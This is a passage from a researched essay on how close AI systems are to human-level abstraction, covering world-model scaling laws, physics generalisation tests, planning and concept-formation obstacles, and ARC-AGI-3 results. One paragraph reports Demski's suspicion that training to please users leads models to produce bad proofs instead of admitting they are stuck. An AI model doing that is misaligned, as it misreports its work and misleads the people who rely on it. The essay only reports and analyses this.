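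For latent prediction, the best evidence comes from Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*. They trained models of 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. A law fitted to the models of up to 2 billion parameters predicted the errors of the two largest well, but it needed an exponent that changes with computation:

L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C)

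On real-robot video, α = 1.91 and γ = 0.023. The error above the floor therefore falls faster as training computation grows, roughly as C^(−0.2) at 10^20 operations and as C^(−0.4) at 10^22. But the formula puts the error for the largest training run only 2% or 3% above the floor, so more computation can reduce it only slightly. Zholus and colleagues conclude that their models are close to saturation and that further progress will probably need more, and more varied, robot data rather than just more parameters.

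The error floor is an estimate that depends on which law is fitted. On simulated kitchens, it was 0.171 under the law with the changing exponent and 0.075 under the ordinary power law, which predicted the larger models less well. A change in the training method also lowered the floor. The "irreducible" error is what remains with this data and this method, so it does not establish a limit on world models in general.

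Other researchers have not yet seen the gains from scale level off. *WoW* (2025), a study of video models for robots, compared models of 2, 7 and 14 billion parameters and found that the larger ones did better. Video quality followed a power law as the training set grew from 30,000 to 2 million samples, with the largest gains at the top of that range.

Visual data may also have to grow faster than text. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) estimates that, for models that learn from text and images together, the best amount of training data grows as C^0.63 for images and C^0.53 for text, where C is the computation used in training. At these rates, a model with 100 times as many parameters would need about 180 times as much text and about 2,500 times as much visual data. Sparse networks, which use only some of their parameters for each input, narrow the gap because they need more text.

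### What a falling error measures

None of these curves directly measures abstraction. In RoboJEPA, the encoder was trained before the scaling experiment and kept fixed, so the smallest and largest models predicted the same vectors. The larger models predicted them more accurately, but the experiment couldn't show whether scale produces more abstract representations. It did show that the choice of representation matters, since Zholus and colleagues got predictable scaling with V-JEPA 2.1's encoder but not with V-JEPA 2's.

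Lower error did bring new skills. The team tested the models as planners in simulated kitchens, and each skill appeared at its own level of training:

| Skill | Approximate training operations |
|---|---|
| Moving the arm to a given pose | 10^20 |
| Doing so while holding an object | 3 × 10^20 |
| Reaching around an obstacle | 10^21 to 10^22 |
| Pushing an object towards a target | 10^22 |

The best argument for scale in the latent-prediction programme is that no model of any size could push objects until its training reached about 10^22 operations, and all the models trained beyond that point began to succeed. But the test was lenient, because a push counted as a success if the object moved towards its target at all.

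The obstacle task also required more than scale. At first, larger models were not reliably better at it, and one with 300 million parameters beat one with a billion. The models had been trained to predict only two steps ahead from their own output, but the task required longer plans. Zholus and colleagues changed the last phase of training to use ten-step predictions and sharper images, and performance then rose steadily with computation. Although the change was small, it would have made a forecast extrapolated from the earlier results badly wrong.

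In the driving study, Besnier and colleagues cut the training footage for a 135-million-parameter model from 5,500 hours to 55, repeating clips to keep the length of training constant. The average error rose only from 0.0939 to 0.0980, which they take as evidence that repeated footage is nearly as good as fresh footage, up to a point. But 55 hours of driving contains few near-collisions or children running into the road, and this shortage would barely affect an error averaged over ordinary driving.

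They also trained two models to follow a requested path. Going from 1.1 to 9 billion parameters reduced one measure of the distance between generated and real video by a quarter, from 32.9 to 24.7, but reduced the average error in the car's path by only about 2%, from 3.92 to 3.84. The two models had different training schedules, so these changes may not be due to size alone. Still, the pictures improved much more than the response to actions, and a planner needs the response to actions.

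### Physical laws or familiar cases

A physical law applies even to speeds and masses that nobody has filmed. A model that has only seen many similar cases may do as well on familiar footage as a model that has learned the law, but fail elsewhere. To tell the two models apart, experimenters have to test them outside the range of their training data.

In a 2024 study by Kang and colleagues, larger models and datasets did not help video generators outside their training range, according to the survey *Generative Physical AI in Vision* (2025). *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that Huberman and colleagues have since found the same failure, and that the models tend to imitate the nearest training example. For example, if a model trained only on fast balls is given a video of a slow one to continue, it may speed the ball up to the slowest speed in its training data.

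In January 2025, *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* tested eight models on real-world scenes and found that realistic-looking video did not imply physical understanding. The paper still suggested that larger and more diverse video collections would probably help, since language models learn grammar from predicting text.

Newer video generators still fail simple tests. *Principia* (2026) compares two objects in the same scene, so the right answer is a relation rather than a number. In some videos, a ball launched from a greater height travelled no further than one launched from lower, and two blocks on springs moved about equally far despite having different masses. One video correctly showed a solid cylinder rolling down ahead of a hollow one. *Apple-π* (2026) reports that video models do worse on scenes that combine several laws than on scenes with only one, such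 as gravity. In the combined scenes, the speed and position at the end of one stage must carry over into the next. The models also did worse on real footage than on simulations governed by the same laws.

Some failures are hard to interpret. *PhysWeep* (2026) tests video generators by prompting them with specific physical values inside and outside a normal range. For pendulums outside the range, LTX-Video produced one usable clip in 110 attempts. The model clearly failed to generate the scene, but clips that can't be measured don't show whether it was imitating a familiar pendulum or had learned nothing it could apply.

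Two other results suggest that tests of the output underestimate what the models have learned. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* examines a model's internal states by approximately reversing the generation process. The researchers could tell from these states whether a video was physically plausible, even when the model's own videos broke the physical laws involved. But recognizing that a video is implausible doesn't require knowing those laws. A person can notice that a ball's flight looks wrong without being able to say where it should have landed.

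The other result comes from *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026), which adapted six video models to a hanging object shaken by an earthquake, using only ordinary video training. A model could learn a higher-order law of motion, meaning one that involves rates of change as well as position, and still fail to make the object swing when it was given only a single starting frame. This may be partly because a still frame doesn't show velocity. The experiment shows that a model can learn a law by predicting video when the training focuses on one system, but it doesn't show that models learn such laws from general footage.

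Supporters of scaling can reply that enough footage would leave very little outside the training range. This is plausible for everyday scenes, which people film constantly, so it might be enough for event 2, a toddler's physical common sense. It is less plausible for combinations of physical properties, because ten possible values each for mass, speed, height, friction and springiness give 100,000 cases for one object and ten billion for two. More coverage alone can't be enough for event 3, because its environments are unfamiliar by definition.

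### Generative simulators and the supply of video

In world-model research, the companies building generative simulators are betting most openly on scale. Oliver Cameron, the head of the start-up Odyssey, told Transformer that current general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". GPT-2 was a 2019 language model from OpenAI that wrote fluent paragraphs but soon lost coherence. Its successor, GPT-3, had more than 100 times as many parameters and was far more useful.

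The publication Transformer reports that sessions in Google's simulator Genie 3 last only a few minutes and that agents inside it can do little besides walk and jump. World Labs, a company founded by the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, wrote that both Genie 3 and a simulator of its own show "what a viewer would see, not what is". A generated city may look perfect from above but fall apart when someone tries to drive through it.

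These descriptions are already becoming outdated, as Google has since released Genie 4 and World Labs introduced a new model, Atlas, in September 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Fei-Fei Li’s World Labs debuts Atlas, a world model showcase* repeats the company's claim that Atlas can build a detailed 3D environment from a single image. According to World Labs' *Research & Insights* page, a real-time version and developer tools followed in November. A 3D scene addresses the problem of the collapsing city, but it isn't enough to predict what will happen when someone knocks over a shelf.

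If simulators are at the GPT-2 stage, the next step could need an enormous amount of video. If the estimate from *Beyond Language Modeling*, which comes from still images, also held for video, a model 100 times larger would need 2,500 times the data. Starting from V-JEPA 2's million hours, that would be 2.5 billion hours. LeCun's slides equate 16,000 hours with 30 minutes of uploads to YouTube, so this would be about nine years of all YouTube uploads. The figure is very rough, but it suggests that the total amount of video in the world is not the tightest limit.

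The kind of video matters more than the amount. Transformer reports that developers ideally want first-person recordings of ordinary tasks, which are much harder to find than text, so start-ups pay people to wear cameras on their foreheads while they cook and do laundry. Recordings that include the actions taken are even scarcer. The 23 public datasets used for RoboJEPA contain 6,692 hours of robot activity, less than half the hours LeCun estimates a four-year-old has been awake.

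Computation is also a constraint. Goldman (2026), in *Why the AI field’s biggest names are betting billions on ‘world models’*, reports that, according to Cameron, each person using the Odyssey 2 model through its API occupies a whole Nvidia H200 chip, which can cost up to $40,000. Such costs limit how quickly a company can learn from its users and how large a model it can afford to run.

Most of the people quoted on this subject have a financial interest in the answer. Cameron's remark is modest about the present, but it also gives investors reason to expect a GPT-3, and his company, Odyssey, recently raised $310 million. Ming-Yu Liu, who told Goldman that a "ChatGPT moment" for physical AI is near, is a vice president at Nvidia, which makes the chips. Li's World Labs announced in September that it was joining AMD, another chip maker. LeCun has the opposite incentive, because his company,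 AMI Labs, has raised over a billion dollars on the premise that scaling language models will not be enough. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted in March that within six months every company would call itself a world model to raise money.

Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, which builds both language models and simulators. He has said that existing techniques, with some innovation, might scale to artificial general intelligence, but he sees a roughly 50% chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing.

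## Obstacles that may need new ideas

Hassabis thinks one or two ideas may be missing. If so, scaling curves cannot predict when researchers will find them. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Brodsky that it is "entirely realistic" to build AIs that develop their own world models, but "we don't yet know how". Present methods could stall on four problems: finding abstractions that have no visible speed, recognising one abstraction in many physical forms, planning across many levels, and creating concepts absent from the training data.

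### Slow features and social facts

H-JEPA's upper levels kept the ant's position and lost much of its pose because position changes more slowly. Many human concepts don't correspond to any slowly changing feature that is visible in a video. Suppose a camera films a café for a month. Carla lends Dev a banknote on the first day, and he hands one back on the last. The debt lasts all month, so it is a very slow variable, but it isn't visible. Once the note is in Dev's pocket, the footage looks the same as if Carla had given it to him as a present.

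Training a model to predict frames does little to make it represent the debt. Doing so would improve its predictions only during the repayment, which takes perhaps ten seconds in a month, or one frame in 260,000. By comparison, representing the colour of the café's walls helps with every frame. Yet some very brief events matter a great deal, such as a half-second nod at an auction that can decide who owns a painting for decades.

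Ruthenis raises a broader problem in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1*, a technical follow-up to his research agenda. Some parts of the world have more levels of organisation than others. Earth has cells, organisms, populations and societies, while Mars has far fewer levels, so no single setting can move a model up one level everywhere at once. In one of his examples, six people live in a city. Three work at a company and three belong to a political movement, with one person in both and one in neither. The company and the movement may hardly affect each other, although they share a member. They could also change at the same pace, in which case a hierarchy based on speed would have no basis for separating them. Ruthenis doesn't discuss slow features or JEPAs, but H-JEPA's stride is a setting of this kind, because each level uses one step length for the whole scene.

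The latent-prediction objective rewards learning features that are predictable rather than features that change slowly. A model that had to predict a month ahead, from sound as well as pictures, would therefore do better if it kept track of who owes what. But the repayment of a debt would still contribute almost nothing to the average error unless the training gave rare moments extra weight.

Text already has this weighting, because people write about the loan and leave out the walls. Slowness is therefore mainly a problem for forecasts about systems trained on sensory data, and for the upper rungs of LeCun's ladder. It matters less for event 2, a toddler's physical common sense, which doesn't require understanding debt.

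A fairly cheap simulation could test the objection. Researchers could simulate many villages whose inhabitants lend, give and repay, where only a few spoken sounds distinguish a loan from a gift and each house has a random colour that never changes. They would then train a hierarchical model on recordings of these villages, without labels or a special loss, and probe its upper levels. If they could recover the debts but not the house colours, the objection would be much weaker. If they still could not recover the debts after increasing the model and the data a hundredfold, further scaling would probably not solve the problem.

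### One concept in many forms

A debt may be a signed paper, a number in a bank's database or a remembered favour. A model that learned about debts from remembered favours could easily miss them in a bank's database, because the two have no low-level details in common. Ruthenis calls the ability to recognise a known abstraction in a new form "truesight".

His approach builds on the natural-abstractions research programme, which treats abstractions as facts about the world rather than habits of the human mind. Suppose a system has low-level parts X₁ to Xₙ and a high-level state Λ. Roughly speaking, Λ is a natural abstraction if it meets two conditions. The parts must be independent once Λ is known,

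P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ)

and each part must be enough by itself to work out Λ. Take a jar of gas at rest and let each part be a cubic millimetre of it. Any one of these samples contains enough molecules to give the temperature and density. Given those two numbers, the exact motions in one sample reveal practically nothing about the motions in a distant one. Any learner that looks for what the samples have in common, whether human or machine, should find the same two numbers.

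In *Research Agenda*, Ruthenis infers that the universe must divide into steps that are simple given the previous ones, because people can understand it despite their tiny working memory. They make sense of a body, for example, by breaking it into organs, tissues and cells and understanding each in terms of its parts. The argument is suggestive, but it may suffer from a selection effect, because the subjects people have managed to understand are the ones that divide well.

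He splits the task of extracting these abstractions into three subproblems and gives his own view of how far each has come:

| Subproblem | The task | Ruthenis's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction-learning | Learn the function from low-level variables to the abstraction they carry | Theory well developed, apparently "highly tractable" |
| Truesight | Recognise a known abstraction when other variables carry it | Solid conceptual understanding, not yet formalised |
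| Dataset-assembly | Cut raw data into sets from which a system can learn abstractions | Only preliminary ideas |

The subproblems depend on each other in a circle. For example, Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, and a glider is a small pattern that drifts diagonally across it. Because a glider moves from cell to cell, statistics about any one cell are of little use for learning about gliders. To learn what a glider is, a program needs many examples, lined up so that their cells correspond. But to line them up, it must first find gliders in the grid, which requires knowing what a glider is. Without that knowledge, it would have to try one transformation of the data after another, a search Ruthenis considers intractable. He has made the least progress on dataset-assembly, the subproblem meant to break the circle.

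Ruthenis's optimism about abstraction-learning is also conditional. He expects machine learning to solve it "given correct formal definitions" of the information that variables hold separately, redundantly and synergistically. Synergistic information can be found only by considering variables together. For example, no single pixel reveals the shape that eight adjacent dark pixels form. *Part 1* acknowledges that information theorists have not settled how to measure redundancy among many variables. Its method also counts some information twice. Two random bits take up two bits of storage, but the method records a third bit for whether they differ. This is a problem for a theory that seeks the shortest description, and Ruthenis warns that his proposed repair may be confused. The basic algorithm also examines every subset of the variables, and a hundred variables have about 10^30 subsets. Forecasts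 should therefore treat even this subproblem as partly open.

Steven Byrnes, who studies brain algorithms and AI safety at the research organisation Astera, criticised the plan in the comments on *Research Agenda*. He thinks a good world model requires an agent that wants something, because there are endless things to find out and wanting something gives the agent a reason to study some and ignore others. For example, somebody who cared enough about wrinkled shirts could discover theorems in the wrinkles, or test whether the creases in a wool shirt depend on the sheep's diet.

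Ruthenis replied that people can provide direction by choosing the data. He added that a world model doesn't have to store every concept in advance, just as a person can combine concepts into "a triangular lightbulb" when needed. If combining concepts takes agency, the human operator can supply it. This answer is reasonable for a model of one chemical plant, but choosing the data means doing part of the dataset assembly by hand, which becomes harder as the subject widens.

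Another commenter, who has published on program induction (the automatic discovery of programs that explain data), thought the plan would require a revolution in that field. Ruthenis replied that a problem's difficulty depends on the available tools. Before the car, he argued, travelling at 120 km/h would have looked like a problem in horse breeding. The commenter accepted that such leaps happen but couldn't see which radically new method Ruthenis was proposing, and asked whether research on natural abstractions had produced any practical algorithms. Ruthenis promised to reply in private messages, so outsiders can't judge his answer.

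This circularity does not necessarily prevent learning. Clustering programs face a small version of it because they need the cluster centres to assign points, but need the assignments to find the centres. They start with random centres and alternate between the two steps until the result stops changing. In neural networks, rough features and rough groupings similarly improve together during training. Some image networks also apply the same detector at every position, so they can recognise a dog anywhere in the picture. Engineers built in that symmetry because they knew about it, but nobody can list the symmetries that connect a banknote with a favour.

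Ruthenis accepts that neural networks search better than symbolic methods, and asks only that the final product be symbolic. The circle is therefore a greater threat to event 4, a readable world model, than to the other events. The circle would look much less serious if a program received raw Game of Life grids and reported gliders as objects with their own laws of motion. Because a programmer could tune a method for gliders, the same code would also need to find the objects in other simulated worlds, and to recognise a concept from one world when a different mechanism produces it in another.

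### Planning a holiday

Long plans would be hard to find even with a perfect world model. Russell gave Brodsky the example of planning a holiday by working out the sequence of 800 million muscle activations in advance. If each activation were a yes-or-no choice, the number of possible sequences would have about 240 million digits. People avoid searching through them by using models at many levels of abstraction. They choose a country, then a flight, then the words of an email to the hotel, and only at the lowest level the finger movement that types the next letter.

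If each step divides into ten smaller ones, nine divisions are enough for 800 million activations. With H-JEPA's stride of two, it would take thirty divisions, and the deepest version of H-JEPA has three. Adding levels made planning worse in one of H-JEPA's test environments.

Adding levels to a planning hierarchy may be easier than handling abstract actions such as "book a flight". That action has no fixed length, and doing it by keyboard takes almost none of the same muscle movements as doing it by telephone. It also has conditions, and an unmet condition may require changing the plan several levels up. If the traveller's passport has expired, for example, the right response may be to choose another country. H-JEPA replans from the top every ten simulator steps, but if a subgoal is impossible and the simulated ant stays where it is, the top level may well select the same subgoal again.

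Russell also pointed out that AI has used world models since the 1950s, so proposing them is not new. For much of that time, programmers wrote the levels of the hierarchy by hand. Systems still need to learn those levels, so this obstacle overlaps with the first two. A system that could learn from experience what booking a flight is, and recognise it in all its forms, would have much of what it needs to plan with that concept.

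LLMs offer a way around the problem because people have written down the upper levels of many plans. Web pages, for example, often divide a trip into steps that travellers find natural. A robot could get those steps from a language model and use a learned world model for the movements. This should work best for familiar activities and less well in places that have no written guide. The language model may also propose steps that the robot's body can't perform. Still, this approach is one reason to expect an earlier date for "any system" than for a mainly sensory one.

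The most informative test would measure how the computation needed for planning grows with task length. Researchers could set tasks that need 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 elementary actions, in an environment without predefined subgoals or written instructions. If the success rate stayed level and the computation per action hardly rose, the system would have learned a usable hierarchy. A high score on only the shortest tasks would be weak evidence of this, because a flat planner might also manage those.

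### Concepts that nobody has written down

People already have the concepts of debts and flights, so a machine could learn them from what people write. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi asks whether machines can form concepts without such help. He calls an idea "originary" if the thinker produced it rather than copying it. For example, children mostly learn to think about chairs for themselves and attach the word later, so their idea is originary even though other people already had it.

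In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), Tsvi, who posts online as TsviBT, argues that an LLM's concepts are fixed, partial and mostly "in the data". The model can combine them in new ways, but it can't rework them when a new situation requires it. He concludes that there must be a point beyond which the model can't follow a new analogy, and that humans can go well past that point. Further training adds more partial concepts, but it takes a lot of data.

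He doesn't think fluent conversation refutes this. When a person talks sensibly about category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, listeners can infer that the person has an intuitive grasp of its objects and would recognise them elsewhere. The inference fails for an LLM because its developers optimise it for tasks that are short, easy to score and common in the data. He also thinks people take an impressive performance as evidence that the model is more general than they expected, but overlook that it is also evidence that the task requires less general intelligence than they expected.

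More text might not help, because people rarely write down how they came to an idea. Tsvi argues that training on text therefore doesn't train the discovery process. Mathematicians, for example, publish the proof and leave out the false starts that led to it.

Demski agreed with part of this. He had found LLMs to be good interactive textbooks on category theory, but they made basic mistakes when he asked for a slightly unusual application. He suspected this was partly because training to please the user teaches a model to produce a bad proof instead of saying it is stuck. He had used older models and had not yet tried the same discussions with models trained to reason at length, so his experience is weak evidence about current systems.

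Demski and Tsvi disagree about an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, in which LLMs trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write its code. For example, a model trained on examples where 1 gives 5, 2 gives 8 and 3 gives 11 might write "3x + 2". Demski thinks this shows a little of the ability to learn concepts from examples, which should grow as models improve. Tsvi replied that the model had only attached a name to elements it already had. His reading fits the example, because the model must already have had multiplication and addition. But people also build new concepts out of old ones, and Tsvi doesn't say exactly when combining old concepts counts as creating a new one. He describes his own account as speculative hints.

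Demski has a better argument, based on reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Training a model only to imitate people does little to push it beyond them, but a model trained to prove theorems is rewarded for valid proofs, however it finds them. Demski expects that such a model will eventually have to invent abstractions in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, to keep improving. A definition that shortened proofs would then help the model earn reward even if no human had ever used it.

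Tsvi's main counterargument is that evolution selected brain algorithms for their effects over whole lifetimes, whereas AI training mostly gives feedback on short tasks. Such training could produce a definition that is useful within one proof, but it does not reward the first steps toward a concept that becomes useful only after years of building a theory around it.

Demski also denies that very capable systems depend on this sort of creativity. He imagines a system that could reach every conclusion that follows from some combination of existing knowledge. It would beat human experts at answering questions in their own fields without having any new concepts. Systems that fell well short of this could still take over the routine parts of AI research and leave people more time for ideas. Tsvi accepts that this would help, but doubts that it would more than double the speed of the research that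 matters. The important ideas "involve deep context and long struggle", he says, and a researcher with ten times as much spare time won't have ten times as many. Demski thinks ordinary AI progress is the better comparison, since small improvements add up and researchers can try again when an experiment fails.

How much this dispute matters depends on the target event. For event 3, forming new concepts from human amounts of experience, the difficulty is designing a test that requires a new concept. If the hidden rule is that heavy objects float when the light is red, a model could pass by combining its existing concepts of weight, floating and redness. The test needs a rule that is awkward to express with familiar concepts.

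World-model research is closer than LLMs are to what Tsvi wants in one respect. A model that learned about support and collision from uncaptioned video would have formed those concepts itself, as a child does. H-JEPA's representation of the ant's position is a very modest example of this, and it stops changing when training ends.

In the discussion under *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Tsvi gives some idea of what would change his mind. He says he could write a short script that printed thousands of definitions of the form "a space where every subset with property P also has property Q", and it wouldn't impress him much that some were new and useful. He would find it "pretty crazy" if an LLM had been the first to find one of the standard notions of curvature. Researchers could attempt a historical version of this test by training a model only on mathematics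 from before anyone defined a given concept, although traces of a concept often appear in the literature long before its definition.

Tsvi also made testable predictions in the debate. He expected that over the next few years LLMs would probably not come up with many mathematical concepts that interest mathematicians, do insightful science on their own, or match models from the time of the debate with 300 times less training data. He later thought he should have said 1,000 or 3,000 times. Demski pointed to the BabyLM Challenge, in which small models reached roughly the level of GPT-2 after training on about as much language as a person hears. Tsvi answered that this was much worse than current models. Demski thought the small budgets explained the gap.

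### What the brain shows about research time

These obstacles may share a solution. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* describes the "one learning algorithm" hypothesis, which goes back to neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's discovery that the cortex has a simple, uniform architecture. If the same kind of circuit learns to see, speak and understand contracts, one discovery might provide slow social concepts, truesight and new ideas. The rival hypothesis, evolved modularity, holds that the brain is a messy collection of specialized mechanisms, and that learning mostly adjusts them.

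Byrnes's position is close to the first. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains that he divides the brain into a learning subsystem, mainly the neocortex and hippocampus, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem. The learning subsystem can learn almost anything, and the steering subsystem sets the goals and rewards that determine what it learns. This fits his objection to Ruthenis, because the steering subsystem would supply the desires that make debts more interesting than wrinkles.

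He has also argued that when a method doesn't learn by imitating people, making it relevant at all would be only slightly easier than making it superintelligent. If he is right, a forecaster might see little progress for years and then several target events almost at once.

A forecast depends on whether the obstacles share a solution. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the four a 50% chance of being overcome by 2035. If they are independent, the chance of overcoming all four is about 6%. If one discovery would remove them all, and nothing else would remove any, the chance is 50%. The overlap between planning and the first two obstacles suggests that 6% is too low.

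There is also evidence that the brain's method is not so compact. In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, John Tooby (2023) writes that evolution packed the human mind with powerful "tricks, hacks, and heuristics". Tooby was a founder of evolutionary psychology, the field most associated with evolved modularity.

Even the learning subsystem uses more than one method. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the hippocampus quickly stores new memories in largely separate groups of neurons, so they don't automatically overwrite old ones, while the neocortex changes gradually, like an artificial neural network. LLMs have nothing that does the hippocampus's job and can't keep learning this way, which many researchers see as a major roadblock.

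Two learning methods are still far fewer than hundreds of special mechanisms. But evolution works in small steps, so each component of the brain's algorithm was probably useful without the later ones. Researchers who rediscover only some of the components should therefore have partial success, which makes the sudden arrival Byrnes expects less likely.

Human brains prove that a physical system can learn new concepts from a human amount of experience, so event 3 is possible. They are weaker evidence for event 4. Ruthenis argues that world models can be readable because people can read their own, but he concedes that parts of them may be accessible only to intuition. Also, nobody can yet read another person's world model by examining their brain.

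The human genome also limits how long the brain's innate design can be. It has about three billion letters, which fit into 750 megabytes, and it has to describe the rest of the body too. But even a short design could take a very long time to find, just as guessing a twenty-character password could take longer than the age of the universe.

Evolution's schedule doesn't help much either, because nobody knows precisely enough how much faster people will be. Nervous systems appeared roughly 600 million years ago, and Tsvi expects people to create general intelligence about a million times faster than evolution did. Taken literally, that would mean 600 years. A factor of ten million would give 60 years, and a factor of a hundred million would give six.

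Human brains prove that human-level abstraction is possible, but that proof was just as good in 1956, when the first AI researchers met at Dartmouth College, so it can't by itself favour 2030 over 2080. Estimates could change if neuroscientists worked out the cortex's learning rules in enough detail to program them, or if one artificial method overcame two of these obstacles without a separate fix for each.

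## How far present systems are from human abstraction

Several tests now give people and machines the same unfamiliar problems, so forecasters can measure part of the remaining gap. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games without instructions, is the test closest to event 3 (learning new concepts from human amounts of experience). The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released it in March 2026.

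### Games without instructions

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, they can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help. The player isn't told the goal and has to discover it, along with what each key does and which shapes matter. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

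The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark made up of games without words, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". The games rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. The designers also checked that the games differed from one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined.

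A system's score on a level is

(h / a)²

where a is the number of moves it made and h is the number that a typical successful person made. If the person needed 10 moves, a system that needs 20 scores 25% and one that needs 100 scores 1%. The score for a level can't exceed 115%, and later levels count for more. A model can reason for as long as it likes between moves at no cost, so the score measures how much experience a system needs and not how much thinking.

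The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but many of its testers failed at some. *VISTA* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, describes how the foundation tested 486 members of the public. Ten people tried each game for at most 30 minutes, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level. The number h is the median among those who finished the level, so players who got stuck don't affect it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

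Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation keeps another 110 secret and uses 55 of them to test commercial models. The secret games are harder than the public ones and use different mechanics. Scores on the 55 games rose very quickly during 2026. In the table, the harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back.

| Date (2026) | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
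| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

Opus 4.6's launch score depends on the version of the scoring rules. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported 0.25% in March, when the human baseline, h, came from the second-best of the ten players. The paper's April revision uses the median instead and gives 0.50%. Both scores are close to zero. If every game had five levels, a system could score about 0.5% by completing the first level of four games as efficiently as a person and failing everything else.

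### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

The two September figures come from the same model and the same games, but the model could remember much more in one test than in the other.

In July, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol scored so badly and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the text passed 175,000 characters. One picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold only about 42 pictures, while a single late level of one public game takes about 50 moves. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again before each move, using brief notes and an incomplete record.

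OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises the older part of a long conversation. With these two settings changed, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

The Provider Adapter harness gives Astra the same two features, while the Standard harness lets it carry forward only the notes it writes down. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores at six settings of reasoning effort, which ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter and from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. Memory therefore seems to explain most of the gap. Extra reasoning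 probably helps in the Standard harness because the model has to reconstruct what it has lost.

The Provider Adapter score is better for comparing models with humans, because its conditions are closer to those of the human testers, who kept their memories between moves. Chollet considers such settings fair if the provider offers them to all its customers and didn't develop them for this benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness is better for measuring progress between models. On it, Astra scored 62.7%, up from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Many reports, including The Next Web's, had instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different setting.

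Even 62.7% is probably higher than the average tester would score. OpenAI's estimate that people score 48% applies to the public games, and there is no reason to expect them to score higher on the secret games, which are harder.

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. Instead, it found that frontier models tend either to miss how a game works or to play it about as efficiently as people. These models are still expensive. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

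### What the puzzle scores leave open

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a step change but does not claim that the model is artificial general intelligence. It had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove this. Unlike a household or a laboratory, the games are small, have definite goals, and follow fixed rules without chance events.

The restriction to core knowledge matters even more for event 3. A person who works out that a grey block moves only when two switches are on has found a new rule, but one made up of familiar ideas about blocks, switches and movement. ARC-AGI-3 shows that a system can discover new combinations of concepts from very little experience, but it was not designed to require a concept that the player lacked.

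Another doubt concerns preparation, and earlier puzzles in the series give some reason for it. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The rule might be that every shape moves towards the shape with the same number of holes. People take about five minutes per puzzle. The best models scored 3.0% in the foundation's tests of May 2025, and the winner of that year's competition, a small model trained partly on synthetic puzzles, scored 24%. By July 2026, Opus 5 had reached 90.4%. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 95.0% for the model it is named after.

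The foundation suspects that some of this progress came from training on similar puzzles. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the prompt contained grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours. Yet in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, as in the colour code for ARC puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how a company could go much further by having a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked, millions of times over. The secret puzzles would then resemble ones the model had already practised, even if no one had leaked them. The colour code proves that the model had seen ARC data, but not that such practice explains its score.

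Partly for this reason, ARC-AGI-3's secret games differ more from its public ones. But companies have been able to study the format since its release, and Opus 5 was the first Claude model Anthropic developed after that. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares its ARC-AGI-3 results with its results on Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, but in one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type, although his test can't show what Anthropic trained on. Forecasters should look for Astra's results on tests like Witness before assuming its skill extends to other unfamiliar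 settings.

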